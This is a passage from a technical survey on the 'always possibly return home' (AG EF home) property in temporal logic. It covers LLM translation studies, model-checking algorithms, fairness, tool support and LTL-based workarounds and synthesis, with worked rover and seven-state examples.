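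*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that sets multiple-choice questions. By April 2025 about 254 users had answered 2,261 of them, 23.44% incorrectly, and a missing G was again the most common error, at 28.68% of the wrong answers. The tutor generates its English sentences from random LTL formulas, so none of them can mean AG EF home. Its English for GF home would be roughly "there will always be a point in the future where home holds". Replacing "will" with "could" gives something close to the reset property.

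### How language models translate them

Most work on automatic translation also targets LTL. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Its specialised system reached 27.8%. Two older general models did worse even with five worked examples in the prompt, with GPT-4o at 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 15.4%. Most of their failures came from not using the supplied names for the basic facts, and had little to do with time. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports much better results for more recent models on its own set of requirements. With a few examples and no special training, they approached or reached perfect scores on most of the set but repeatedly failed on two requirements. The models did best where each phrase corresponded directly to an LTL operator or a basic fact.

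Bayat, Ozay and Jungers (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, found that accuracy falls as the correct formula gets larger and its temporal operators more deeply nested. The reset property has a short formula, but it is hard to translate because no LTL formula expresses it. A translator that can output only LTL must either refuse or return a substitute such as GF home, and a benchmark that scores answers against a reference LTL formula has no correct reference for this property. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example traces for its test sentences, which it builds from 43 templates, but traces would not expose the error because no set of them can show a user the difference between R1 and R2.

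The nearest work on ability uses *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which replaces CTL's path quantifiers with statements about what agents can enforce. The formula ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩F home is true at a state if the rover has a strategy that gets it home whatever the other agents do. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had two experts write 1,100 English requirements with their formulas in ATL or its extension ATL\*. Small open models trained on part of this collection got up to 84% of the held-out translations right, while the best commercial model, given a few examples, got 86%. A language model marked the translations. Among the models compared as markers, Llama-3.3-70B agreed best with the human experts, while the strongest commercial models rejected too many faithful paraphrases.

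In one of the 1,100 requirements, a drone "can guarantee that it will return to base" sooner or later, and so can a rover. The correct translation is ⟨⟨Drone⟩⟩F at_base and ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩F at_base. Like EF home, these formulas apply only at the start of the mission. To require the rover to keep this ability wherever it goes, one has to write ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩F at_base, where the empty set of agents works like CTL's A. This is stronger than the reset property and answers the meteorite objection, since a rover that only a storm can free from the ditch has no strategy for getting home. Aruta and colleagues do not report separate results for requirements of this nested form, and none of the other translation studies reports a test of AG EF home.

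## Checking the reset property with a branching-time model checker

A model checker can decide the reset property of a finite system with two graph searches. A backward search from the home states finds every state that can reach home, and a forward search from the initial state finds every state the system can enter. The system has the reset property if the first set contains the second.

### The backward search

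The backward search starts with the home states. In each round it adds every state that has a step to a state already in the set, and it stops when a round adds nothing. The result is the smallest set Z that satisfies

Z = home ∨ EX Z

In words, a state can reach home if it is a home state or has a step to a state that can. A solution of such an equation is a *fixpoint*, and the smallest solution is the *least fixpoint*.

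An example system has states 0 to 6 and starts at state 0, its only home state. Its steps are 0→1, 1→2, 1→3, 2→0, 3→4, 3→6, 4→3, 4→5, 5→2 and 6→6.

| Round | States added | Steps responsible |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | none, since 0 is a home state |
| 1 | 2 | 2→0 |
| 2 | 1 and 5 | 1→2 and 5→2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4→5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3→4 |
| 5 | none | |

The search never adds state 6, because its only step leads back to itself. The system can reach state 6 by the path 0→1→3→6, so it lacks the reset property. Deleting the step 3→6 fixes this. State 6 still can't reach home, but the system can no longer reach state 6, and state 3 still has its other step.

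Z must be the least fixpoint. The set of all seven states also solves the equation, because state 6 has a step to itself. A checker that computed the greatest fixpoint would pass every system, since every state has a successor.

CTL model checkers can also avoid the forward search by rewriting AG EF home as "not EF not EF home" and searching backward twice. In the example, the first search starts from home and finds every state except 6. The second starts from state 6 and finds all seven states, so AG EF home is false everywhere, even at the home state 0. After the repair, the second search finds only state 6, and the formula is true at the other six states.

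This is an instance of the general method that Randour presents, which computes the set of states satisfying each part of a formula, starting with the innermost part. Barnat's *CTL Model Checking* gives the backward search as a short program. The program keeps a list of states whose predecessors it has not yet examined, and each state enters the list at most once. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of states and steps.

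### Components without an exit

Another test for finite systems uses *strongly connected components*. Two states belong to the same component if each can reach the other, so a component may be a single state. A component has no exit if no step leads out of it. A finite system has the reset property exactly when every reachable component without an exit contains a home state.

Once the system leaves one component for another, it can never come back, because otherwise the two would be a single component. Since there are finitely many components, every state has a path into a component with no exit. The path can continue to a home state if that component contains one; otherwise the component is a trap, because no home state can be reached from it.

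The seven-state example has two components. States 0 to 5 form one, because the cycle 0→1→3→4→5→2→0 passes through all of them. State 6 forms the other, which has no exit and contains no home state. Without the step 3→6, the larger component has no exit either, and it contains state 0.

Standard algorithms find the components in a single forward exploration, which is convenient when a tool can run a model forward but cannot easily compute a state's predecessors. The test does not work for infinite systems. In a counter that starts at 0 and increases forever, every component has an exit, so the counter would pass the test although it never returns to 0.

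### What a counterexample looks like

When a system violates "the rover never collides", a model checker can return a path that ends in a collision, which anyone can follow to confirm the fault. A path alone cannot show that a system violates the reset property. The path 0→1→3→6 shows that the system can reach state 6, but not that state 6 is a trap. If the system also had a step 6→5, the same path would exist and the reset property would hold.

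A complete counterexample therefore has two parts: a path from the initial state, and a closed set of states that contains the path's last state. A reader can check it by confirming that the path is possible, that no step leaves the set, and that the set contains no home state. In the example, the closed set is {6}. If a tool prints only the path, a forward search from its last state can supply the set by collecting every reachable state.

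Jančar and Leroux define counterexamples for Petri nets in the same way, with a closed set that may be infinite but has a finite description. In *Incremental, Inductive CTL Model Checking* (2012), Hassan, Bradley and Somenzi describe a checker for hardware designs that returns a trace to a bad state and a proof that no home state is reachable from there. The proof is a formula that is true of the bad state, stays true after every step, and is false of every home state, so it describes a closed set without listing its members.

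A system that passes can have a certificate too, which numbers each reachable state by the round in which the backward search added it. Every state except the home states then has a step to a state with a lower number. In the repaired example, the numbers along the route 3→4→5→2→0 are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Anyone can verify the numbers one state at a time without repeating the search.

### Fairness constraints can hide a trap

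Many model checkers let the user add a *fairness constraint*, a condition that must be true infinitely often along a path for the path to count. Users typically add one to exclude runs in which a scheduler ignores one process forever. Under a fairness constraint, E means "on some fair path" and A means "on all fair paths".

Fairness constraints change the reset property in two ways. A path back to the reset state counts only if it can continue as a fair path. More dangerously, a trap counts as a violation only if some fair path starts inside it. Hassan and colleagues give a translation of CTL formulas with fairness that makes both conditions explicit.

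Suppose the rover has no radio contact in the ditch, and the designer of R2 adds the fairness assumption that contact occurs infinitely often. No fair path then starts at Ditch, so the checker ignores that state and R2 passes. The assumption was probably meant to rule out a permanent radio failure, but it also rules out the accident that the reset property should detect. The constraint "home is true infinitely often" would hide every trap. It is therefore worth checking AG EF home without fairness constraints first, then considering whether each constraint added later could fail inside a trap.

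### Which logics can express the property

CTL is the simplest of the standard logics that express the reset property. CTL\* can also combine this property with requirements that CTL cannot express. For example, Randour gives a formula requiring that a is eventually always true on every path and that b always remains reachable. Neither CTL nor LTL can express this combination.

The *modal mu-calculus* has operators for fixpoints instead of F, G and U. In it the reset property is

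νY. ((μZ. home ∨ ◇Z) ∧ □Y)

Here ◇ means "in some next state", □ means "in every next state", μ stands for the least fixpoint and ν for the greatest. The inner part is the backward search, and the outer part defines the largest set Y of states that can reach home and whose successors all belong to Y. Tools can compute the inner fixpoint first and then the outer one, because the inner part does not contain Y.

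HyperLTL, a less obvious candidate, puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula, so the formula can compare several runs of the same system. People use it in computer security, for example to require that two runs with the same public inputs also have the same public outputs. A HyperLTL formula can require that some run exist, so the comparison of R1 with R3 does not rule out HyperLTL. But *The linear-hyper-branching spectrum of temporal logics* (Finkbeiner and Rabe, 2014) proves that HyperLTL cannot distinguish two systems with equal traces, because whether a formula holds depends only on the system's set of traces. R1 and R2 therefore show that HyperLTL cannot express the reset property either.

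The proof again relies on states that share labels. If every state has a unique label from a known finite list, HyperLTL can express the property. For each label s, the formula requires that if some run reaches s, then some run passes through s and is at home at that point or later. In R2, Field and Ditch have the same labels, so a run that passes through Field and returns home would wrongly count as an escape from Ditch.

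HyperCTL\* also allows quantifiers inside temporal operators. Finkbeiner and Rabe show that it includes CTL\*, so it can express the reset property for all systems. For this property alone, an ordinary CTL checker is enough.

### Which tools accept the formula

A tool may use the notation of CTL and still reject AG EF home, because the formula has one path quantifier inside another.

| Tool | Accepts the nested property? | Form of the property |
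|---|---|---|
| NuSMV and nuXmv | yes | `CTLSPEC AG (EF home)` |
| LTSmin | yes | CTL, CTL\* or the mu-calculus |
| mCRL2 | yes | `[true*]<true*.home>true` |
| PRISM | yes | `A [ G E [ F "home" ] ]` |
| Storm | in a probabilistic version | PCTL, with bounds on probabilities instead of A and E |
| UPPAAL | no | one path quantifier per query |
| SPIN | no | LTL |
| TLC, the model checker for TLA+ | no | linear-time formulas |

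The grammar in NuSMV's *CTL Specifications* allows any CTL expression as the operand of a temporal operator, so formulas can nest to any depth. NuSMV's successor, nuXmv, also accepts the reset formula at its prompt, through `check_ctlspec`. Formulas in mCRL2 refer to actions rather than to labels on states. The mCRL2 version of the reset formula means that after any sequence of actions, some further sequence ends with the action "home", so the modeller has to give each home state a self-loop with that action.

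UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with real-time clocks, is the easiest to misjudge. Its queries `A[]` and `E<>` correspond to AG and EF, but according to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, the tool does not implement nested formulas. In *How to check a simple LTL formula in a TA* (2024), a thread in UPPAAL's user group, a user wanted to check that whenever one sensor value was at most 5, another could still rise above 2. UPPAAL rejected the query because it had an `E<>` inside an `A[]`. Marius Mikučionis confirmed that nested quantifiers were not supported and suggested trying the "leads to" operator instead.

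"Leads to" requires the second event to follow the first on every path, so the replacement query would have tested whether the second sensor must rise above 2, rather than whether it can.

### How much checking costs

CTL model checking takes time proportional to the size of the system multiplied by the length of the formula. Barnat also gives a memory bound proportional to the number of states multiplied by the length of the formula. Because AG EF home has a fixed length, the time and memory needed to check it grow linearly with the size of the system.

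LTL model checking is also linear in the size of the system, but the standard algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same is true of CTL\* model checking.

However, checking a property in CTL does not always take less computation, because some properties have much shorter formulas in LTL. Randour gives the example of finding a path that visits each of n places in a graph exactly once. The transition system has one state for each place, any of which can be the start, and an extra state that is reachable from everywhere. A short LTL formula describes a path that visits all n places and is in the extra state after n steps. Such a path has only enough steps to visit each place once. The obvious CTL formula lists all n! possible orders. If a CTL formula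 of polynomial length existed, it would give a fast algorithm for a problem that most computer scientists believe has none.

The comparison matters little for the reset property, because LTL cannot express it. In practice, the main difficulty is the number of states in the system. A model with 30 yes/no variables can have more than a billion states, and each further variable can double that number. A checker that stores every state separately soon runs out of memory.

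### Checking large finite systems

*Symbolic* model checkers represent a set of states by a formula over the system's variables instead of listing the states one by one. The formula "the battery is empty", for example, can stand for millions of states. Older tools usually store these formulas as *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs), compressed graphs that represent Boolean functions. Newer methods often use a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist.

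The SAT-based method of Hassan and colleagues checks the property without computing the full set of states that can reach home. It first marks every state without the label "home" as undecided, then looks for a path from the initial state to an undecided state. If it finds one, it checks whether that state can reach home. A state that cannot is a counterexample. Otherwise, every state on the path to home can also reach home, so the method unmarks those states and looks for another reachable undecided state. The system satisfies the property when no undecided state is reachable.

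On the seven-state example, the method might first find state 1, and the route 1→2→0 would clear states 1 and 2. It could then find state 3, and the route 3→4→5→2→0 would clear states 3, 4 and 5. The only suspect left would be state 6, which has no route to state 0. On a large design, clearing a few states at a time would take too long, so the method tries to generalise each route by dropping the values of variables that don't affect it. This can clear many states at once.

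Hassan and colleagues tested the method on 363 CTL properties of 33 models, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. The method timed out on 85 properties. VIS, a model checker based on BDDs, timed out on 98 when it first computed the reachable states and on 102 when it did not. The new method alone solved 23 properties, and only VIS with the reachable states computed first solved another 15, so it makes sense to try both. The paper does not give separate results for reset properties. Hassan and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary because they knew of no collection of branching-time properties from real designs.

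The yearly Model Checking Contest, which tests tools on Petri nets, provides more recent results. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers six tools and 1,953 instances of 147 models. Each run had 16 GB of memory and at most an hour. Tapaal gave the most answers in the CTL category, 46,079, or about 74% of the formulas. In the LTL category it answered about 93%. The CTL formulas are of many kinds, so the 74% is not a success rate for the reset property.

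The contest also includes liveness, which is closer to the reset property because a net is live if every transition always remains possible. Kordon and colleagues group liveness with four other yes/no questions, such as whether a net can deadlock. ITS-Tools answered about 94% of the questions in this group, more than any other tool, but the published summary gives no separate figure for liveness.

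The answers were also reliable where the organisers could assess them. Tapaal and ITS-Tools each had more than 30,000 CTL answers assessed, with no errors. TY, a new tool developed with generative AI, got 16 of 13,463 wrong. For 13,900 of Tapaal's CTL answers, no other tool gave an answer to compare with. All these answers apply only to the model given to the tool, and simplifying a system to model it can add or remove a trap.

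### Systems with infinitely many states

No algorithm can decide the reset property for every program with unbounded variables. Research tools such as T2 accept CTL formulas about programs with integer variables, but they may not return an answer.

Petri nets can also have infinitely many states, because the number of tokens can be unbounded. For them the question is decidable, though extremely hard. Jančar and Leroux prove this for all *semilinear* sets of home markings, which are the sets definable by formulas that use only addition, comparison and logical operators on whole numbers. For example, the markings in which place A holds twice as many tokens as place B form a semilinear set. An algorithm for a more restricted class has existed since 1989.

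Their proof reduces the problem to ordinary reachability. They define a *non-reachability core* as a set of states that cannot reach home, such that every other state that cannot reach home can reach the core. The reset property then fails exactly when the system can reach the core. In a finite system, one state from each component that has neither an exit nor a home state forms a core. In the seven-state example, the core is {6}.

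If a Petri net has a single home marking with n tokens, the core consists of all the *low points* that cannot reach home. A low point is a marking from which the net cannot reach any marking with fewer tokens in total. Every marking can reach a low point, because the total cannot fall forever. A low point with more than n tokens cannot reach home, because the total would have to fall. Only finitely many markings have n tokens or fewer, so an algorithm for reachability can test the low points among them one at a time.

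There may be infinitely many low points, but they have a finite description. If a net can lower its total from some marking, it can still do so after extra tokens are added, by firing the same transitions. A finite list of smallest markings therefore describes all the markings that are not low points.

The general problem is *Ackermann-complete*, even with one starting marking and one home marking, so the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In a slightly more general problem, where the home markings can be all the markings reachable in a second Petri net, it is undecidable whether the first net can get back to one of them.

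Verifying a certificate that a net has the reset property is much easier than finding one. Jančar and Leroux describe a certificate that consists of a closed set containing the starting markings and a finite list of transition sequences. From any marking in the set, the net can get home by repeating the first sequence some number of times, then the second, and so on. Checking this certificate can still take a long time, but the time is bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height.

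## Checking the reset property when the tool accepts only LTL

SPIN and TLC accept only linear-time formulas, but engineers can still use them to check the reset property by doing part of the work outside the formula. They can add a label, split the question into many smaller ones, consider only certain runs, or change the system. Similar methods help when a tool has to build the system from an LTL specification.

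### Adding a label for the ability to return

The most direct method settles the branching-time part first and gives the result to the LTL tool as a label.

1. Export the system's states and steps, and run the backward search from the home states.
2. Add the label "can_return" to every state that the search finds.
3. Check the LTL formula G can_return.

The label can_return is true exactly where EF home is true. A system satisfies G can_return if the label is true at every state of every run, which means at every reachable state, so the result is always the same as for AG EF home. In R1, both states get the label. In R2, Ditch does not get it, so the tool returns a run through Field into Ditch as a counterexample.

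CTL\* model checkers do the same thing internally. They give each subformula that begins with A or E its own label and then treat that label like any other, as Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov (2017) explain in *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis*.

An engineer who has exported the graph and run the backward search could settle AG EF home with one more search, without the LTL tool. The label is more useful when the ability to return is part of a larger requirement. Suppose that the rover may give up its way home only after an operator approves. With the new label, this is an ordinary LTL formula:

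(G can_return) or (can_return U approved)

The main danger is an outdated label. If someone deletes the step from Field to Dock in R1 but keeps the old labels, the tool passes R3. A script should therefore recompute the labels after every change to the model.

In TLA, a formula can define the label from the specification itself. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport writes Next⁺ for a sequence of one or more steps that a system allows. The formula "some Next⁺ sequence leads from here to P" is true or false of a single state, and "always possibly P" means that this formula is true of every reachable state. Lamport notes that verifying such formulas would require different tools from those for ordinary TLA properties.

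### Asking two questions about each state

If every state s has its own label, also written s, the LTL tool can do all the work. For each state there are two questions:

- Does G(not s) hold? If so, s is unreachable.
- Does G(s implies G(not home)) fail? If so, some run passes through s and is at home at that point or later.

The system has the reset property exactly when, for every state s, at least one answer is yes. An unreachable state cannot break the property. If s is reachable, the answer about G(not s) is no, so the other answer determines whether the system can get home from s. If that answer is yes, some run visits s and then home, and the part between them is a route home from s because no other state carries the label s. Conversely, if there is a route home from s, a run that reaches s and follows this route violates G(s implies G(not home)).

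| State of R2 | Does G(not s) hold? | Does G(s implies G(not home)) fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | no | yes |
| Field | no | yes |
| Ditch | no | no |

R2 fails because of Ditch, so the method also identifies a state in the trap.

The drawback is that a model with a million states may need two million checks. Checking G(s implies G(not home)) first saves some work, because if it fails, the other check for s is unnecessary, but many checks remain. In *Checking that all expected values of a variable are seen* (2019), a thread on the TLA+ mailing list, a newcomer wanted to confirm that a hardware state machine could reach all its states. The newcomer knew that a counterexample from TLC can show that a state is reachable, but considered this impractical for a large specification.

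### Checking actual return under strong fairness

GF home rejects R1 only because of the runs that stay in Field forever, which strong fairness of transitions excludes. In a finite system, this assumption is enough to turn GF home into a test for the reset property:

AG EF home holds exactly when every run that is strongly fair to each transition satisfies GF home.

For one direction, suppose that a finite system has the reset property, and take any strongly fair run. Since there are finitely many states, the run visits some state s infinitely often. By fairness it takes every step from s infinitely often, so it visits every successor of s infinitely often. The same argument applies to the successors' successors, and so on, so the run visits every state reachable from s infinitely often. By the reset property, at least one of these is a home state, so the run satisfies GF home.

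For the other direction, suppose that the system lacks the reset property. Then some finite path leads to a state in a trap. We can extend this path into a run by cycling through the outgoing steps of each state, taking the next one at each visit. This run is strongly fair, but it never reaches home after entering the trap, so it violates GF home.

In R1, every strongly fair run visits both Dock and Field infinitely often. In R2, every strongly fair run ends in Ditch, because a rover that kept visiting Field would eventually have to step into Ditch. In R3, every strongly fair run ends in Field.

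Without built-in support for strong fairness, the engineer has to write the assumption into the formula. Each step from a state s to a state t needs the condition

(GF s) implies GF(s and X t)

and the formula to check is "all these conditions together imply GF home". Such a long formula is practical only for very small systems. *Model checking with strong fairness* (2006) describes a better approach, which handles strong fairness inside the algorithm and leaves the formula short.

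Some tools apply fairness to named actions instead of single transitions, and this may be too weak. Suppose the action "drive" includes both the step from Field to Dock and the step from Field to itself. A rover that drives around the field forever is then fair to the action, so GF home fails for R1 even under fairness. A failed check therefore doesn't settle whether the reset property holds. A pass still shows that the property holds if every finite path can continue into a fair run, because the rotation argument then works with any such continuation.

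A pass also doesn't mean that the rover will come home, because we add the fairness assumption only to test whether it can. Van Glabbeek and Hofner (2019) warn that careless use of fairness assumptions can give false verification results, and treating this pass as a guarantee of return would be an example.

The equivalence can fail in infinite systems. Suppose a rover is on an endless road with marker posts numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where home is post 0. It can always drive one post forward or back, so it can always return home. But if it only drives forward, it visits each post just once, so its run is strongly fair even though it never returns home.

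Continuous models need a different definition of fairness. If wind pushes the rover by a random distance, each exact next position may have probability zero, and no run can take uncountably many transitions infinitely often. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies fairness to small open regions instead. If a region lies entirely within the set of possible next positions infinitely often, a fair run must enter it infinitely often. The paper proves that almost every run of a system with this kind of random disturbance is fair in this sense, so any property that holds on all fair runs holds almost surely. A property can also hold almost surely but fail on some fair runs, because the outcome may depend on how likely each disturbance is, for instance if the wind usually blows one way.

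### Relative liveness and fairly correct systems

Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper study the same connection between possibility and fairness for other linear-time properties in *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*. They say that a system satisfies a property *within fairness* if every finite beginning of a run can continue into a run that has the property. An older name for this relation is *relative liveness*.

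One example is a server that answers each request with a result or a rejection, depending on whether a resource is free. The server violates GF result because it can reject requests forever after someone locks the resource. But the resource can always become free again, so the server satisfies GF result within fairness. In a faulty version, nobody can free the resource after it is locked, so no fairness assumption can make GF result true.

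The reset property holds exactly when the system satisfies GF home within fairness, meaning that every finite journey can be continued so that the rover is home infinitely often. If the rover can always get home, it can continue any finite journey by going home again and again. Conversely, if every finite journey can be continued this way, the rover has a route home from every reachable state. The equivalence also holds for infinite systems. However, the runs must show which state the system is in. If we compare only traces over the label "home", R2 passes, because the trace {home}, ∅, ∅ does not show whether the rover is in Field or in Ditch.

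Deciding whether a finite system satisfies an arbitrary LTL formula within fairness is PSPACE-complete. Even when a system does satisfy a formula within fairness, some strongly fair runs may violate it. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper give the example of a single-state system that can perform a or b at every step. It can always perform a twice in a row, but a run that alternates between a and b is strongly fair and never does so. They prove that adding states can always make every strongly fair run satisfy the formula, without changing the possible sequences of actions. GF home needs no extra states because it only requires visits to states that already exist.

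Varacca and Völzer (2006), in *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, call a system *fairly correct* if some fairness assumption makes it satisfy its specification. *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems* (2013) roughly describes such a system as one whose set of faulty runs is "very small". Fair correctness requires a definition of fairness that does not depend on a particular list of conditions, and Völzer, Varacca and Kindler (2005) give one in *Defining Fairness* that covers all the popular notions.

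Lamport describes a version of the definition as a game in which two players take turns adding a finite number of states to a run, using only steps the system allows. A property is a fairness property of the system if the second player can always make the infinite run satisfy it. With GF home as the property, the second player wins on R1 by driving home at every turn, but the first player wins on R2 by driving into the ditch at the first turn. A system therefore has the reset property exactly when GF home is a fairness property of it, or equivalently when it is fairly correct with respect to GF home.

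For other formulas, fair correctness can be stricter than satisfaction within fairness. Any finite run of R1 can be extended to one that stays home forever, so R1 satisfies FG home within fairness. But in the game, the first player can drive out at every turn, so R1 is not fairly correct with respect to FG home. Varacca and Völzer prove that checking whether a finite system is fairly correct with respect to an LTL formula has the same complexity as ordinary LTL model checking.

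### Lamport's method for proving possibility

Lamport's 1998 method also works for infinite systems, but it requires a proof rather than an automatic check. It applies to TLA specifications that consist of an initial condition Init, an action N that describes the allowed steps, and fairness conditions.

A behaviour is in the *closure* of a specification if every finite beginning of it can be extended to a behaviour that satisfies the specification. A specification is *machine closed* if its closure contains exactly the behaviours that Init and N allow. The fairness conditions then never rule out a finite beginning that Init and N allow. If we added GF home to R2 as a supposed fairness condition, the result would not be machine closed, because it would rule out the beginning Dock, Field, Ditch. Lamport argues that any specification that models a real implementation should be machine closed.

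To prove that P is always possible:

1. Choose an action M that allows only some of the steps in N, typically those that lead towards P, and choose fairness conditions that keep the system taking M steps.
2. Prove that P is true infinitely often in every behaviour that satisfies Init, N and these fairness conditions and from some point on takes only M steps.
3. Prove that every finite beginning allowed by Init and N can continue into such a behaviour.

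The system can therefore switch to M steps and reach P, whatever has happened so far. If the original specification is machine closed, the system can then go on to satisfy its original fairness conditions. The third step follows from a general result of Lamport's whenever the new fairness conditions are weak or strong fairness of actions whose steps are all M steps.

Lamport's example has two integer variables, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step raises or lowers x by 1 or, if x is 0, may instead raise or lower y by 1. The system never stops. It can always reach y = 17, but it may never do so, because x could increase forever. Strong fairness of individual transitions does not exclude this run, because it never visits the same state twice.

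For M, Lamport chooses the steps that move x towards 0 and, once x is 0, move y towards 17. If x = −3 and y = 20, for example, three steps bring x to 0 and another three bring y to 17. In general, this takes |x| + |y − 17| steps. Once x is 0 and y is 17, no M step is possible, so the behaviour in the proof stays there forever. The original system isn't allowed to stop, but the proof needs only the finite part up to y = 17.

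Finding M takes ingenuity, but Lamport shows that a suitable choice always exists. Each state gets a number, the fewest steps it needs to reach P, and M contains the steps that lower this number by one. The backward search gives the states of a finite system the same numbers. Lamport uses them to prove that the method is *relatively complete*, which means that every true "always possibly P" is provable if the specification's closure is provable, the required formulas are expressible, and every valid statement about single steps is provable.

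The 2025 book adapts the idea for tools that check properties automatically. The engineer adds strong fairness conditions for some of the system's actions and checks GF P. These conditions keep the specification machine closed, so they do not change which states are reachable. A pass therefore means that P is always possible, but a failure may only mean that the engineer chose the wrong conditions.

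Lamport referred the newcomer on the mailing list to the 1998 paper. The hardware machine could move between a and b, from b to c, and from c back to a, so it could alternate between a and b forever and never visit c. The specification already contained weak fairness, but only to keep the machine from stopping. Weak fairness of the step from b to c would not help either, because it applies only to steps that stay possible, and this step is impossible whenever the machine is in a. Under strong fairness of this step, the machine must visit c infinitely often, and TLC can confirm this. The newcomer's formula also had a misplaced quantifier, so it required the variable to equal a, b and c at once.

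### Adding a return procedure to the system

Instead of proving that a way home exists, engineers can build one into the model and test it.

1. For each state, choose the step that the rover should take when an operator calls it back.
2. Add a second copy of every state for a rover that is on its way home. Give the copies the label "request", add a step from each original state to its copy, and let the copies follow only the chosen steps until the rover is home.
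3. Check G(request implies F home).

A call can arrive in any reachable state, so if the check passes, the chosen steps lead home from every reachable state. The rover could take the same steps in the original system, so that system has the reset property. If some states had no step to the copy, R2 could still pass the check.

Conversely, if the original system has the reset property and the rover controls its own steps, some procedure passes the check, such as one that always moves to a state with a lower number in the backward search. However, somebody has to design the procedure, and the model may double in size. The procedure plays the same role as M in Lamport's proof, except that it can become part of the product.

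The check is stronger than the reset property because it tests one procedure. In R1, a procedure that keeps the rover in Field fails although a route home exists. The difference is greater when the rover does not control the outcome of its actions. Suppose the command "drive home" takes the rover either to Dock or, if its wheels slip, back to Field. The reset property holds, but no procedure can satisfy G(request implies F home), because the wheels might slip every time. This extra strictness may be welcome for a safety requirement.

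### Synthesising a system with a way home

In *reactive synthesis*, a tool builds a system that reads inputs from its environment and produces outputs, and the specification must hold for all inputs. A specification is *realisable* if some system satisfies it. LTL is the usual language for synthesis, despite the risk that the tool delivers R3.

Bloem and colleagues solve this by making the system produce additional outputs that describe its own routes. For the reset property, one extra output d is enough. In each state, d names the input that the environment should send next if it wants the system to go home. The specification then includes

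G((G the input follows d) implies F home)

This LTL formula guarantees a route home because the system has to accept every possible input, so the environment can always follow d, and if it does, the system gets home. Conversely, any system with the reset property can satisfy the formula by letting d point along a shortest route. R3 fails because no input leads home from Field.

A general CTL\* specification can require several kinds of route, and these may meet in one state but leave it in different directions. Bloem and colleagues therefore number the routes from 1 to k and add an output d₁, …, dₖ for each. Every subformula of the form Eφ also gets an output v, which is either 0 or the number of a route that makes φ true. The value 0 makes no claim. The translated specification contains, for each number j,

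G(v = j implies ((G the input follows dⱼ) implies φ))

where φ may refer to the outputs for smaller subformulas. With a large enough k, the resulting LTL specification is realisable exactly when the original CTL\* specification is. The designer can hide the extra outputs afterwards.

One of their examples has a single input r and a single output g, which we can read as "request" and "grant". The specification is

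EG ¬g ∧ AG EF ¬g ∧ EF g

It requires a run without any grants, a run with a grant, and the constant ability to reach a state without a grant. The last of these is the reset property with ¬g in place of home. The general rule gives k = 5. Leaving out an auxiliary output for the A subformula, which Bloem and colleagues note is unnecessary, the translation begins

v(EG ¬g) ≠ 0 ∧ v(EF g) ≠ 0 ∧ G(v(EF ¬g) ≠ 0)

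and adds three conditions for each j from 1 to 5:

- G(v(EF ¬g) = j → (G dⱼ → F ¬g))
- G(v(EG ¬g) = j → (G dⱼ → G ¬g))
- G(v(EF g) = j → (G dⱼ → F g))

Here G dⱼ means that the input follows dⱼ from now on. A two-state machine satisfies the whole formula. It starts at t₀, switches states on input r, and stays in the same state on ¬r.

| State | Output g | v(EF ¬g) | v(EG ¬g) | v(EF g) | Directions |
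|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | false | 2 | 2 | 3 | d₂ = ¬r, d₃ = r |
| t₁ | true | 2 | 0 | 0 | d₂ = r |

From t₀, route 2 stays at t₀ forever, making EG ¬g true, and route 3 goes to t₁, making EF g true. The two routes need different numbers because they start in the same state but require different inputs. For AG EF ¬g, the output v(EF ¬g) must be nonzero in both states. t₀ already has no grant, and route 2 leads from t₁ back to t₀. The output v(EF ¬g) therefore works like the label can_return, except that the system produces it together with directions.

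The number of routes k can be exponential in the length of the CTL\* formula, so the LTL formula can be exponentially longer. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case time is doubly exponential. The longer formula does not add a third exponential, because it is a long conjunction of short conditions and the size of the corresponding automaton is roughly the sum of their sizes. The translated problem can therefore still be solved in doubly exponential time, the same bound as for direct CTL\* synthesis.

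The method can produce larger systems than necessary. A numbered route must leave a state in the same direction every time, so it cannot go round a loop once and then leave. For the formula EX(g ∧ X(g ∧ F ¬g)), the smallest system has two states, but the translation needs three. The reset property avoids this problem because a shortest route to the reset state never visits a state twice. The translation is also poorly suited to proving that no system exists, because the usual approach negates the formula, which turns the conjunction into a disjunction and seems to add a third exponential.

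Bloem and colleagues compared the translation with a CTL\* synthesis tool, using arbiters, which decide which of several clients may use a shared resource. They ran two LTL tools on the translated formulas, one based on a constraint solver and the other on games. Each run was limited to three hours. The LTL times below are for the smallest number of routes that worked.

| Specification | Clients | Branching-time requirements | CTL\* tool | LTL, solver | LTL, game |
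|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| res_arbiter | 3 | reset | 25 s | 40 s | 7 s |
| res_arbiter | 4 | reset | 7,380 s | timeout | 30 s |
| prio_arbiter | 3 | reset | timeout | 4,318 s | 26 s |
| loop_arbiter | 3 | reset, and one possible run per client | 6,360 s | timeout | timeout |
| user_arbiter | 1 | several possible sequences | 3 s | 1,855 s | timeout |

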